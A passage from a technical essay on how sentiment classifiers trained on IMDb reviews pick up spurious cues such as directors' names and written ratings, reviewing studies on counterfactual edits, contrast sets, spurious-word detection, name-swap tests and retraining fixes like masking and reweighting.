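| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

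The SVM trained on 1,700 original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. This can happen if, for example, the opinion words in a positive review add 0.8 to the score and the rest of the text, including genre, plot and names, adds 1.0. After the edit, the opinion words subtract 0.8 but the rest still adds 1.0, so the total is +0.2 and the output is still "positive".

Training on more unedited reviews improved most models' accuracy on edited reviews, but not that of naive Bayes. As its training set grew from 1,700 to 19,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 74.9 to 84.3 percent on original reviews but fell from 47.3 to 42.8 percent on edited ones. BERT was only about five points less accurate on edited reviews than on original ones at either size. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pre-training may have exposed it to text in which the spurious patterns did not hold.

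They also deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews and trained the models on what remained. This text was compatible with either label, but the simpler models (the SVM, naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM) still learned a link between it and the label. They classified 58 to 60 percent of the original test reviews correctly, compared with 49 percent for BERT.

Some of the losses in the table may come from patterns introduced by editing rather than from shortcuts in the original reviews. Workers who made a review positive most often inserted words such as "great", "good" and "best". A classifier trained on edited reviews can rely on such words, which would explain why the SVM scored 91 percent on other edited reviews but only 58 percent on originals. BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77 percent of the time. But these words should make edited reviews easier to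 classify, so the poor result of the SVM trained on originals suggests that the unedited text outweighed the inserted words.

### The same test with expert editors

For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues rewrote the same 488 test reviews themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. A contrast set is a test example together with one or more slightly altered versions that usually have a different label. The IMDb contrast sets have one altered version per review, and three researchers spent about 70 hours making them.

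BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8 percent on the original reviews to 84.2 percent on the altered ones. On a sample, people who had not written the alterations scored 94.3 percent on the originals and 93.9 percent on the altered versions, so the altered reviews were not much harder to understand. BERT had scored higher on the crowd's edits, at 88.3 percent after training on 19,000 original reviews.

Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, which was 77.8 percent. This is about the lowest value possible with accuracies of 93.8 and 84.2 percent (93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0), so BERT must almost never have been wrong on both versions of a review. It was therefore wrong on exactly one version in about 22 percent of pairs. Because the two versions have opposite correct labels, BERT must have predicted the same label for both in these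 pairs, even though the opinion was reversed.

### What these edits show about names

The director's name usually stays in the text while the opinion around it changes. In one published contrast set, about a film by a director called Park, "all Park's effort" appears in both the dismissive original and the admiring revision. In another, about a collection of eleven short films, both versions name the director Y. Chahine.

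Such edits turn $r$ into $1-r$. If 80 percent of the original reviews that mention a director are positive, 20 percent of the edited ones are, as in the invented run of bad films. A classifier that relies on the name will lose accuracy on the edited set. But the edits also reverse the correlation for every other unedited word. These include the genre, title, characters and harmless words such as "my" and "has", which Kaushik and colleagues found among the SVM's strongest features. The total loss therefore doesn't show how much each word contributed.

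Comparing the loss on reviews with and without a particular name would help, but the sets are too small. A name in 0.5 percent of reviews would appear in two or three of the 488. The irrelevant features that Kaushik and colleagues list include "horror" and "romantic" but no director. To isolate a name's effect, researchers need the opposite edit, the name-swap test.

A classifier that scores well on edited reviews may still rely on director names. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can reveal a fault but cannot confirm its absence. If a name adds 0.7 to the score and the opinion words add or subtract 3, the classifier labels both the original and the edited review correctly, but the name can still decide the label of a review with weaker opinion words.

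### Whether training on edited reviews helps elsewhere

Adding the edited reviews to the training data affects a director's name the same way it affects "horror". The invented director from the section on weights had 16 positive and 4 negative reviews, which gave the name a naive Bayes weight of 1.39. Adding an edited version of each review brings in 16 negative and 4 positive ones. The name now has 20 of each, so its weight falls to $\ln 1=0$ without anyone having to know that the name was a problem.

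Kaushik and colleagues tested whether this improves accuracy on text from outside IMDb. They compared models trained on 1,700 original reviews plus their edited versions with models trained on 3,400 originals, using Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews of local businesses. The models trained with edited reviews were more accurate in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp, and naive Bayes gained as much as 15.7. However, BERT was 1.7 points less accurate on original IMDb reviews.

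In a follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a small linear model of why this works. A hidden common cause influences two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but only $x_1$ affects the label. For reviews, $x_1$ could be the opinion in the text and $x_2$ the director's name. If the classifier measures $x_1$ perfectly, it gives $x_2$ no weight. If it measures $x_1$ with random error of variance $\sigma^2$, it falls back on $x_2$. Setting every other variance and the effects of the common cause to 1, and writing $a_1$ for the true effect of $x_1$, their formulas simplify to

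$$\beta_1=\frac{3a_1}{3+2\sigma^2},\qquad \beta_2=\frac{a_1\sigma^2}{3+2\sigma^2}.$$

With no measurement error, the weights on the opinion and the name are $a_1$ and 0. With $\sigma^2=1$ they are $0.6a_1$ and $0.2a_1$, and with very large errors the name gets all the weight. On this account, a model that recognises opinions better relies less on names, which fits BERT's smaller losses. (If the opinion causes the text, as it probably does in movie reviews, the name gets some weight even without measurement error.) Training on edited reviews breaks the link between $x_2$ and the label, so the errors no longer matter. The researchers call the analysis speculative and acknowledge that real text is much messier.

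Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) doubted that edits were worth the effort. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, they worked with sentence pairs instead of reviews. Adding edited pairs improved results on outside data, but adding a similar number of ordinary pairs did just as well, and the edited pairs sometimes made models worse on especially difficult examples.

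Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how editing can backfire. The edits that remove the weight of "spielberg" also remove the weight of any genuine evidence the editor leaves unchanged. Suppose an editor changes "boring" to "gripping" but keeps "I kept checking my watch". That complaint now occurs with both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it. In their linear model, when the genuine and spurious signals are equally strong, edits that cover less than about 77 percent of the genuine signal produce a worse classifier than no edits at all.

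They then trained RoBERTa on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edited versions, with one type of edit at a time. After training on edits that only inserted words, it got 79 percent of other insertions right but only 55 percent of the edits that involved negation. When trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, it got 69 percent of the negation edits right. The advantage of edited pairs on outside data disappeared above roughly 2,000 training examples, and with a training set of similar size RoBERTa did better on ordinary pairs (73.8 percent against 70.0). Pairs with a negation word were already more likely to be contradictions, and the edits strengthened this shortcut by making contradictions even more common among them.

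Results are more favourable for sentiment, which Joshi and He did not test. *CREST* (2023) reports that adding human edits to IMDb training data improved results on every outside dataset. Sentiment may suit this method because people can reverse most of a review's opinion with a few kinds of edit, whereas the relation between two sentences can depend on almost any word. The argument about variety still seems to apply to sentiment, though. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) found that looser, machine-written rewrites could work better than minimal human edits in some settings.

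The original study lacks the comparison that matters most for cost. Ordinary movie reviews come with ratings and are almost free, while each edit took five minutes of paid work, so a fair test would compare 1,700 edits with many thousands of extra reviews. Kaushik and colleagues did train models on 19,000 original reviews, but they give no results for those models on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp.

### Moving classifiers from IMDb to other data

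In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 10,000 examples from each of four sources and tested every model on all four. They measured F1, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced. The table compares the F1 scores, multiplied by 100, of models trained on IMDb with those of models trained on the same kind of data as the test.

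| Test data | BERT, trained on IMDb | BERT, trained on same source | RoBERTa, trained on IMDb | RoBERTa, trained on same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 91.3 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Amazon products | 91.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| Hotels | 84.1 | 96.3 | 82.9 | 96.7 |
| Twitter | 69.0 | 82.6 | 62.2 | 85.6 |

Neither model scored lower on Amazon reviews than on IMDb. On Twitter, BERT scored 22.3 points lower, but even a BERT trained on tweets scored only 82.6, so 8.7 points of the drop reflect the difficulty of tweets and the other 13.6 reflect the change of source. Hotel reviews are easier to classify than film reviews, so the 7.2-point drop on them understates the effect of the change of source, which is 12.2 points.

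Even the corrected gaps don't measure shortcut use, because they can also come from differences in language between sources. Tweets are short and full of slang and user names, and a model trained on long reviews may not have learned how people praise things in them. Hotel guests complain about noise and dirt, which rarely come up in film criticism. Harkare and colleagues expected spurious words to explain the gaps and tested this by measuring how much the influence of individual words shifted between sources. Across twelve transfers, three versions of this measure had almost no correlation with the gap (0.21, 0.04 and 0.007).

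They also point out that RoBERTa does better than BERT on the source it was trained on but loses more on Twitter, and they take this as a sign that it relies more heavily on shortcuts. The pattern is weak, because averaged over all training sources, the two models lose nearly the same amount on hotel reviews, and RoBERTa loses less on Amazon and IMDb.

Two experiments come closer to measuring the effect of shortcuts. Harkare and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for relying on the most influential quarter of the words in each text, assuming that many of these words are spurious. The gap on Twitter was 24.4 points, compared with 26.1 when they penalised randomly chosen words instead. This 1.7-point difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, and some of the penalised words surely do indicate sentiment.

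In the other experiment, from the follow-up by Kaushik and colleagues, they trained an SVM on IMDb reviews after replacing parts of the text with random words. Replacing the passages that people had marked as deciding the label lowered accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 29 on Yelp. Replacing everything else lowered accuracy by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. If 1.5 points is a fair estimate of how much the surrounding text hurt accuracy on Yelp, shortcuts account for only a small part of the accuracy this classifier lost in going from IMDb to Yelp.

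These transfers tell us little about the effect of directors' names, which rarely occur in hotel reviews or restaurant complaints. A transfer from IMDb to Rotten Tomatoes would be more informative, since the names would still appear but the texts would be shorter, but Harkare and colleagues did not include one. Their results do give a rough estimate of how much film-specific knowledge improves scores on IMDb. BERT trained on Amazon reviews scored 88.2 there, 3.2 points below BERT trained on IMDb, and for RoBERTa the difference was 2.3 points. These differences include the effect of everything a model learns from film reviews but not from product reviews, from the vocabulary of acting and plot to the names of directors. The estimate may be somewhat low, because Amazon also sells films and its reviews mention some of the same people.

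## Identifying shortcut words and deleting them from the classifier

Repairing a classifier by deleting shortcut words requires identifying them first. A drop in accuracy on new data doesn't show which words caused it, and weights alone don't distinguish shortcuts from words that express an opinion, since "spielberg" and "masterpiece" both have large positive weights in the opening figure of Wang and Culotta's paper. Head-based attribution and the neighbourhood score rank words by what happens inside a transformer, but a person still has to decide which of the top words express an opinion. Wang and Culotta tried to automate that decision.

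### Comparing similar contexts

The ideal experiment would replace "spielberg" in a sentence and ask a reader whether the label had changed. Doing this for hundreds of words in thousands of sentences would be slow, so Wang and Culotta search the dataset for sentences that already resemble the edited ones. Statisticians call this matching, and use it to estimate the effect of a treatment (here, the presence of a word) when there is no randomised trial.

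For each sentence $s$ that contains the word $w$, they remove $w$ and keep up to five words on either side. A pre-trained BERT turns this context into a vector. They then look through the sentences without $w$ for the context with the highest cosine similarity, and call that sentence $s^*$. With labels of +1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated treatment effect of $w$ is the average difference over the $N$ sentences that contain it:

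$$\tau_w=\frac1N\sum_{s\,:\,w\in s}\big(y_s-y_{s^*}\big).$$

One match pairs "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both sentences are positive, so the difference between their labels is zero, which is evidence that the name does not determine the label. Another match pairs the positive "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with the negative "it's rare to see a movie that". Their labels differ by 2, which is evidence that "refreshing" is a genuine word.

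That second match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the negative label applies to the whole snippet and the match depends on at most ten words of it. "Rare" is not a criticism, and a sentence that begins this way could easily go on to praise the film.

Bad matches also make a name look more important than it is. The invented director with 16 positive and 4 negative mentions has an average label of 0.6. If every match has the same label as its partner, the effect is zero. If the matches are so poor that their labels are random, those labels average about zero and the effect stays near 0.6, the original correlation. A genuine word with the same counts could also get 0.6, but from good matches.

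Wang and Culotta found very similar treatment effects for the spurious and genuine words in their opening figure. They noticed that the quality of the matches was a better clue, since genuine words tended to have closer matches. They don't explain why, but critics probably use words like "refreshing" in stock phrases that recur in many reviews, while the text around a director's name is more specific to one film.

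### Training a classifier to sort the words

Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second logistic regression, which classifies words instead of sentences and outputs the probability that a word is spurious. The candidates were the 366 words with large weights, for which they had 8,882 matched sentences, or about 24 per word. Human annotators marked 90 of the words as spurious and 174 as genuine. The inputs for each word are its treatment effect, the effect calculated from only the five closest matches, its original weight, several measures of match quality and some measures of how the vectors of the matched contexts differ.

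The classifier that separates spurious words from genuine ones had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.776 on movie words left out of its training. This means that, given a random spurious word and a random genuine one, it rated the spurious word as more likely to be spurious about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A version trained on words from Kindle book reviews scored 0.741 on the movie words. The small drop suggests that someone with a new collection of reviews might not need to label any words.

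The version trained on Kindle reviews correctly gave "spielberg" a high probability of being spurious. It didn't need to have learned anything about film directors, because its inputs are mostly general facts about matches. The movie-trained version ranked "benigni", the surname of the Italian actor and director Roberto Benigni, among the five most clearly spurious words. But the Kindle-trained version's top five included "intelligent", which a critic could well use as praise. Wang and Culotta trace many of the mistakes to rare words with too few good matches, and most directors' names are rare.

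Even with good matches, a small treatment effect can belong either to a name or to a word of praise that appears alongside other praise. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, give the example "This movie is excellent and marvelous". The sentence is still positive without "excellent", so the word's effect there is small. They code the labels as 0 and 1, so the largest possible effect is 1. In Kindle reviews, the average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but 0.239 when the rest had three more positive words than negative ones.

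Cheng and colleagues propose to estimate the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency instead. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a sentence is positive with the word and $p_0$ the chance without it, given the rest of the sentence. If the word never pushes a sentence in the negative direction, their formulas reduce to

$$\mathrm{PN}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1},\qquad \mathrm{PS}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

In a neutral sentence, "excellent" might raise the chance of a positive label from 0.5 to 0.9, an effect of 0.4 and a PS of 0.8. In a sentence that already contains praise, it might raise the chance from 0.90 to 0.98. The effect shrinks to 0.08, but PS is still 0.8 because the word cuts the chance of a negative label by four fifths in both cases. PN, however, falls from 0.44 to 0.08. The assumption about direction also fails for words such as "not" and "hardly", as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

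They tested the idea on words labelled by Wang and Culotta's annotators. They took the 90 movie words that each method ranked most spurious and counted how many the annotators had also called spurious. The match was 34.8 percent when ranking by treatment effect and 39.3 percent when ranking by PN and PS. If all the candidates came from the 264 labelled words, picking at random would get 34 percent, so ranking by treatment effect was barely better than chance. A trained word classifier reached 46.1 percent with PN and PS but only 31.5 percent with treatment effects. The 31.5 percent is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.776, and their version of Wang and Culotta's classifier may have been weaker than the original.

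### What deleting the words gained and cost

Wang and Culotta used the ranking to delete words from the sentiment classifier's vocabulary, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tracked the sentiment classifier's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive sentence higher than a random negative one. They measured AUC separately on the majority and minority groups, using the same number of sentences for each word so that frequent words did not dominate.

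Deleting words raised the AUC on the minority group by up to 20 points and lowered it on the majority group by about 20. The majority group was larger, so the overall AUC fell gradually as more words were deleted. Deleting candidate words in the order the word classifier ranked them worked much better than deleting them in random order. On Kindle reviews, minority-group AUC rose by up to 30 points, and the ranking learned from movie words worked better than the one learned from Kindle words.

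If deletion helps sentences that contradict the correlation as much as it hurts those that follow it, it improves overall performance only when more than half of the affected sentences contradict the correlation. This is a rough guide, since AUCs don't average as neatly as accuracies. New reviews that resemble the training data will rarely meet that condition, so a developer who deletes "spielberg" is giving up some accuracy now to reduce errors if Spielberg later makes several bad films.

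Part of the lost accuracy also matters less than it seems, because the name helped the classifier guess the labels of snippets that express no opinion. Deleting the name makes the classifier worse at predicting the critic's verdict from those snippets without impairing its ability to recognize sentiment expressed in the text.

A simpler way to remove names is to keep only words from a published list of opinion words. Wang and Culotta tried this with a lexicon of 2,724 positive and 5,078 negative words, and got an AUC of 0.776 on the movie snippets, coincidentally the same as the word classifier's. Across their datasets, the lexicon scored about 0.05 to 0.2 below deletion guided by the word classifier. It lacked words that express an opinion only in a particular field, such as "typo" in a book review, and a fixed list treats "joke" the same way whether a film has good jokes or "is a joke".

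Deleting one name may not remove everything the classifier has learned about the director, because the titles of his films and the names of his regular actors occur in many of the same reviews. Retraining without "spielberg" can raise the weights of those words instead. Wang and Culotta did not test for this, but it follows from how logistic regression divides weight among words that occur together.

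Cheng and colleagues replaced suspect words with a blank and also found that accuracy rose as they replaced more words. But their test set contained only sentences in which a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, so it could not measure any accuracy lost on other sentences.

### Swapping one name for another

In a linear classifier, replacing one director's name with another changes the score by exactly the difference between their weights. With a transformer, researchers have to make the swap and run the model to measure the change. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) turned this swapping test into a general procedure in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*. It needs no labels because it only compares the model's outputs with one another.

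The researcher collects sentences that refer to a person and picks one such reference in each. Every name on a list then takes its place in turn, which gives a set of sentences that differ only in the name. If $f(x)$ is the score for the original sentence and $f(x_n)$ the score with name $n$, the average shift that the name causes is

$$\mathrm{ScoreSens}(n)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big[f(x_n)-f(x)\big].$$

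A second measure is the gap between each sentence's highest and lowest scores across all the names, averaged over the sentences. A third compares the sentences that fall on one side of the decision threshold before and after the swap, because a shift in the score matters most when it changes the label.

Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced pronouns with the names of controversial public figures. Their sentiment model gave scores from −1 to +1. For an average comment, the gap between the highest and lowest scores across names was 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the source. "I hate Rihanna" got −0.60 and "I hate Katy Perry" got −0.10. These gaps are large partly because of the choice of names, and adding more names can widen them but not narrow them. The standard deviation across names was smaller, at 0.07 to 0.08.

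They also tested a model that scores comments for toxicity. Names affected its score most in comments with few other signs of toxicity, so a swap test on directors should include lukewarm and ambiguous reviews as well as clearly positive and negative ones.

Real reviews are harder to edit than short comments because a review may mention a person many times. Earlier tests avoided this difficulty by using handwritten templates, such as a name followed by "feels" and an emotion. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) builds its test sentences from real IMDb reviews and tweets. The program finds people's names, then uses a second tool to find every other expression that refers to the same person. When it changes "Jake" to "Julia", it also changes "he" to "she" and "his" to "her". If a sentiment classifier gives the two versions different labels, the program reports the pair as a failure.

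Asyrofi and colleagues looked for bias by gender, occupation and country of origin, but the same steps would work for directors with a few adjustments. If a review credits *Jaws* to another director and the model has learned who directed the film, the error might change the score, rather than the new name. The tester should therefore replace titles as well, or choose reviews that mention none. The tester should also remove comparisons, because changing the name can change their meaning. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" ought to get different scores, and a review that calls a newcomer's film "worthy of Spielberg" is a milder case. Neither group tested directors' names. The closest case is the planted actors in GPT-2, whose names were artificially linked to the label.

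### Written ratings in IMDb reviews

The swap test can only check words already suspected of being shortcuts. Other methods can find shortcuts without a starting guess. In natural IMDb reviews, they have found several times that classifiers use the ratings, such as "4/10", that many reviewers write in the text.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, used a program that searches for the smallest edit that reverses a classifier's prediction. The program blanks out the words to which the classifier is most sensitive, and a language model fills the gaps with text meant to fit the opposite label. The program varies how much text it blanks out until the prediction flips. The classifier was a large RoBERTa model with 95.9 percent accuracy. In one review that praised the acting and called the film fun, changing "7/10" to "4/10" alone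 made the prediction negative.

They then looked at 902 reviews in which the program needed to change at most 5 percent of the text. The words it removed most disproportionately to make a review negative were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable". No name appears among the top five words removed or inserted for either label. This is some evidence that names were not this classifier's main weakness, but the count excluded words with fewer than ten occurrences, and a list of only five words is unlikely to include any individual director.

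Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, found the ratings by a different method. They trained BERT on IMDb reviews, took 2,500 test reviews that it had labelled negative and kept the salience scores of the five most salient words in each. Salience measures how strongly a model's output would respond to a small change in one word's vector. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the reviews into five groups with similar salient words.

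Four of the five groups centered on words such as "terrible", "worst" and "boring". In the fifth, which held 5 percent of the reviews, the top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". A search for typical phrases showed that 245 of the 2,500 reviews contained a written rating. The fifth group included half of those reviews, and 98 percent of the reviews in it had a rating. When Ebert and colleagues instead clustered the reviews by simple statistics linking words to labels, only 12 percent of the reviews in the best group had a rating, compared with 10 percent in the whole sample. A "3" can occur in any review, so its link to the label is weak, and the pattern becomes clear only from how the model uses it.

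At least 12 percent of all reviews in the collection contain a rating. The method worked because ratings are this common, and it would probably miss directors, whose names are rarer. A name that occurs in 0.3 percent of reviews would appear in seven or eight of the 2,500. Ratings also share a few digits and a slash, whereas reviews that mention Spielberg share no salient word with those that mention another popular director, so the algorithm would have nothing to group them by.

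Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) measured how much written ratings affect a classifier's predictions in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They trained BERT on 5,000 IMDb reviews and tested it on 100 others, all with a written rating. Deleting the rating changed 9 percent of the predictions. Subtracting it from 10, so that a 1 became a 9, changed 34 percent. Giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 changed 38 percent. The rest of the text therefore outweighed a contradictory score in more than 60 percent of reviews, although Ross and colleagues suggest that a classifier may ignore that text when a review contains a score.

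A rating is probably not spurious in the way a name is. Reviewers write "4/10" to state their verdict, but they would write "directed by Steven Spielberg" whatever they thought of the film. Adding "2/10" to a neutral plot summary makes it a negative review, so a rating has a high probability of sufficiency, while the name's is close to zero. A classifier that must not react to the director may still use the score, since the score depends on the opinion. One of the crowd workers who rewrote reviews for Kaushik and colleagues treated the rating this way, changing 3 stars to 8 as part of reversing an opinion.

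Pezeshkpour and colleagues count ratings as an artifact, which assumes that the task is to infer sentiment from text that does not state the label. A rating in an IMDb review nearly does state it, because Maas and colleagues derived the labels from the reviewers' own star ratings. Ratings therefore leak the label and inflate the score on a benchmark of reading ability, but a studio that wants to know what reviewers thought has no reason to delete them, because they are good evidence.

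Digits can still mislead a classifier. If it has learned to treat "4" as evidence of a negative review, it may misclassify a review that says "4 out of 5", or one that quotes someone else's score to disagree with it. In these cases, the shortcut is relying on the digit without accounting for the scale or the surrounding sentence.

### Checking whether the model uses a correlation

The UNMASK system (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) starts from correlations in the training data and tests each one to see whether a trained model depends on it.

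A language model, GPT-4o, first reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be spurious. It must write each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. One IMDb pattern, for example, returns true if the review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". The same code can count occurrences, check an edit and later divide the training data into groups. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and the system discards near-duplicate patterns.

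UNMASK next divides a sample of 5,000 labelled examples into two parts and looks for patterns associated with one label in the first part. The odds of that label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it, and the association must be significant after a correction for testing many patterns at once. Patterns that pass must then pass again in the second part. UNMASK scores the remaining patterns, giving equal weight to the strength of the association, the share of examples covered and how often the pattern predicts the right label, and keeps the top ten.

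UNMASK now uses the sentiment classifier for the first time, checking its predictions on the minority group for each pattern. If the classifier predicts the pattern's usual label there more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern might be a shortcut, or it might just occur in texts that are difficult for other reasons.

To find out, GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still holds. For each original $x$ and its edited version $x'$, the change in the model's probability for the pattern's usual label $y_k$ is

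$$\Delta p=p(y_k\mid x')-p(y_k\mid x).$$

Ravuru and Srivastava call a pattern exploited if the average change is a statistically significant fall of more than 3 percentage points. They then retrain part of the model on training examples with equal numbers for each combination of exploited pattern and label.

The test found many shortcuts in other tasks. In sentence pairs, BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa exploited six. In online comments labelled for toxicity, both models exploited all ten. Neither model seemed to use one of the sentence-pair patterns, but this result is less certain than it appears because it rests on only 27 edited pairs. The probability fell by about 7 points on average, and with so few pairs the test had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

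Eight of the ten IMDb patterns were common enough to test. BERT exploited none of them, and the average change was a fall of 0.67 percentage points. All ten patterns consisted of opinion words, such as "stupid" and "crap" or "bad" and "worst", and none contained a name.

This makes the zero easy to misread. Ravuru and Srivastava write at one point that the model has learned to ignore these correlations, but a sentiment classifier that ignored "excellent" and "terrible" could hardly reach 92 percent. The test requires edits that keep the review's label. When GPT-4o removes "excellent" from a positive review, it usually substitutes something like "first-rate" to preserve the praise, and a competent classifier should give the same answer. The result shows that BERT does not depend on those exact words when others express the same opinion. The same requirement would make the test much more informative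 for a director's name, because replacing it with any other name leaves the opinion intact.

Ravuru and Srivastava also skipped the verdict and tried to remove the eight patterns anyway. The table shows percent accuracy for BERT after ordinary training on IMDb and after three of the eight repairs they tested:

| Test data | Ordinary training | DFR | SCER | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 92.07 | 91.85 | 92.02 | 72.22 |
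| SST-2 | 87.84 | 88.99 | 87.61 | 84.17 |
| Yelp | 91.41 | 90.66 | 91.77 | 79.94 |
| Tweets | 78.95 | 75.28 | 80.10 | 62.75 |

DFR keeps the network fixed and retrains only its last layer on the balanced groups. SCER adds terms to the loss that discourage reliance on the pattern and penalise errors in the worst group. Both leave accuracy on IMDb almost unchanged and have mixed effects elsewhere. LEACE erases the directions in the model's internal vectors that carry the patterns, which lowers accuracy on IMDb by 20 points. So BERT needs the information these words convey, and treating them as shortcuts and erasing them would be a mistake.

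All the sentiment results come from one training run of one model, BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava had a person check 100 of the edited texts, and 94 had kept their label, but all 100 came from the two tasks other than sentiment classification.

UNMASK was also unlikely to test a director's name. In a sample of 5,000 reviews, a name that occurs in 0.3 percent of them appears in about 15, and only four or five of those fall in the part used to confirm the correlation. If 80 percent are positive, that is far too few to reach significance. The coverage score then further favours common patterns. GPT-4o could get around the rarity of individual names by proposing one broad pattern for many well-liked directors, but it would have to pick them without seeing the labels.

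## Changing the training data or the training procedure

A developer can remove "spielberg" from a word-count classifier by deleting one entry from a list. In a transformer, the name's effect passes through many components, so weakening it requires changing the training reviews or the training procedure. Some methods require the developer to have a list of names beforehand, others require the developer to know which reviews contradict the usual pattern, and a few require neither.

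### Masking and replacing names

The most direct method is to remove directors' names from the reviews before training. This requires a list of directors or a program that finds people's names, like the one in BiasFinder. Masking replaces every name with the same placeholder, so the classifier can't learn a separate weight for any director. For example, "The new Spielberg is long" becomes "The new PERSON is long".

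The placeholder can acquire a sentiment weight of its own, though. Suppose a balanced collection has 3,000 positive and 2,400 negative reviews that name a director. Naive Bayes then gives "PERSON" a weight of ln 1.25, or 0.22. This is far below the invented director's 1.39, but it applies to every review that names anybody. The developer also has to mask names in new reviews, because a pre-trained model may already associate them with positive or negative sentiment.

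Random replacement swaps each name for another from the list. "Spielberg" then appears in reviews of every director's films, and the weights of all the names move towards the same value, 0.22. The text stays fluent, and new reviews need no editing. With either method, as with deletion, the film titles left in the text can take on part of the name's weight.

Both methods hurt accuracy when the opinion depends on the name. After masking, nobody can tell whether "on a level with Spielberg" was praise. Random replacement is slightly worse, because the classifier may see "on a level with Seagal" with a positive label and learn to disregard such comparisons. But if the name decides the label in only one mention in a hundred, as in the earlier estimate for *Titanic*, guessing would still get about half of these right, so accuracy on reviews that name a director would fall by roughly half a percentage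 point.

In the closest experiment to masking names, Kaushik and colleagues replaced everything outside the opinion passages with random words, which lowered accuracy on IMDb by 10 points but raised it on outside data. Names are a tiny part of the replaced text, so masking them alone should lower IMDb accuracy by far less, and would probably raise accuracy on outside data by less too.

A gentler version leaves the names in place and penalises the classifier when a word changes its prediction too much. Frees and Pollack add this term to the loss:

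$$L_{\text{REG}}=\mathbb E\big[(g(X,1)-g(X,0)-\hat\tau)^2\big].$$

Here $g(X,1)$ is the predicted probability of a positive label with the word in the review, $g(X,0)$ is the probability without it, and $\hat\tau$ is an estimate of the word's genuine effect. For a director's name, the developer can set $\hat\tau$ to zero. For "love", someone has to estimate it, and Frees and Pollack estimated 2.9 percentage points, far less than the raw difference of 18.4. That estimate is unreliable, because when they planted effects of known size in the reviews, the same training scheme gave estimates that were off by 5 to 13 points on average. They also did not measure whether the penalty improved accuracy on the reviews where "love" misleads the classifier.

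### Balancing the labels for each name

Balancing the training data keeps directors' names in the reviews but removes their correlation with the sentiment labels. The developer has to know which names to balance and which reviews contain them.

A crude way to remove the correlation for the invented director, who has 16 positive and 4 negative reviews, is to drop 12 of the positive ones. That leaves four of each, so the naive Bayes weight of the director's name falls to ln 1, or zero. But this discards 60 percent of the reviews that mention the director, along with everything else a classifier could have learned from them.

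Reweighting keeps all 20. Each positive review counts 10/16 = 0.625 times in the loss and each negative one 10/4 = 2.5 times, so both sides add up to 10. In logistic regression, the first gradient for the name was −6. It is now

$$0.625\times16\times(-0.5)+2.5\times4\times0.5=-5+5=0,$$

and if the other words are neutral, the name never gets a weight.

The four negative reviews now carry half the total weight, so their peculiarities have more influence on the classifier. A standard formula for the effective number of examples, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives 12.8 for these 20 reviews. A large network may also memorise the four, after which their errors are close to zero and multiplying them by 2.5 has little effect. Neither reweighting nor dropping reviews helps with a director who has three positive reviews and no negative ones, because there are no negative reviews to weight more heavily and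 balancing the labels would mean dropping all three.

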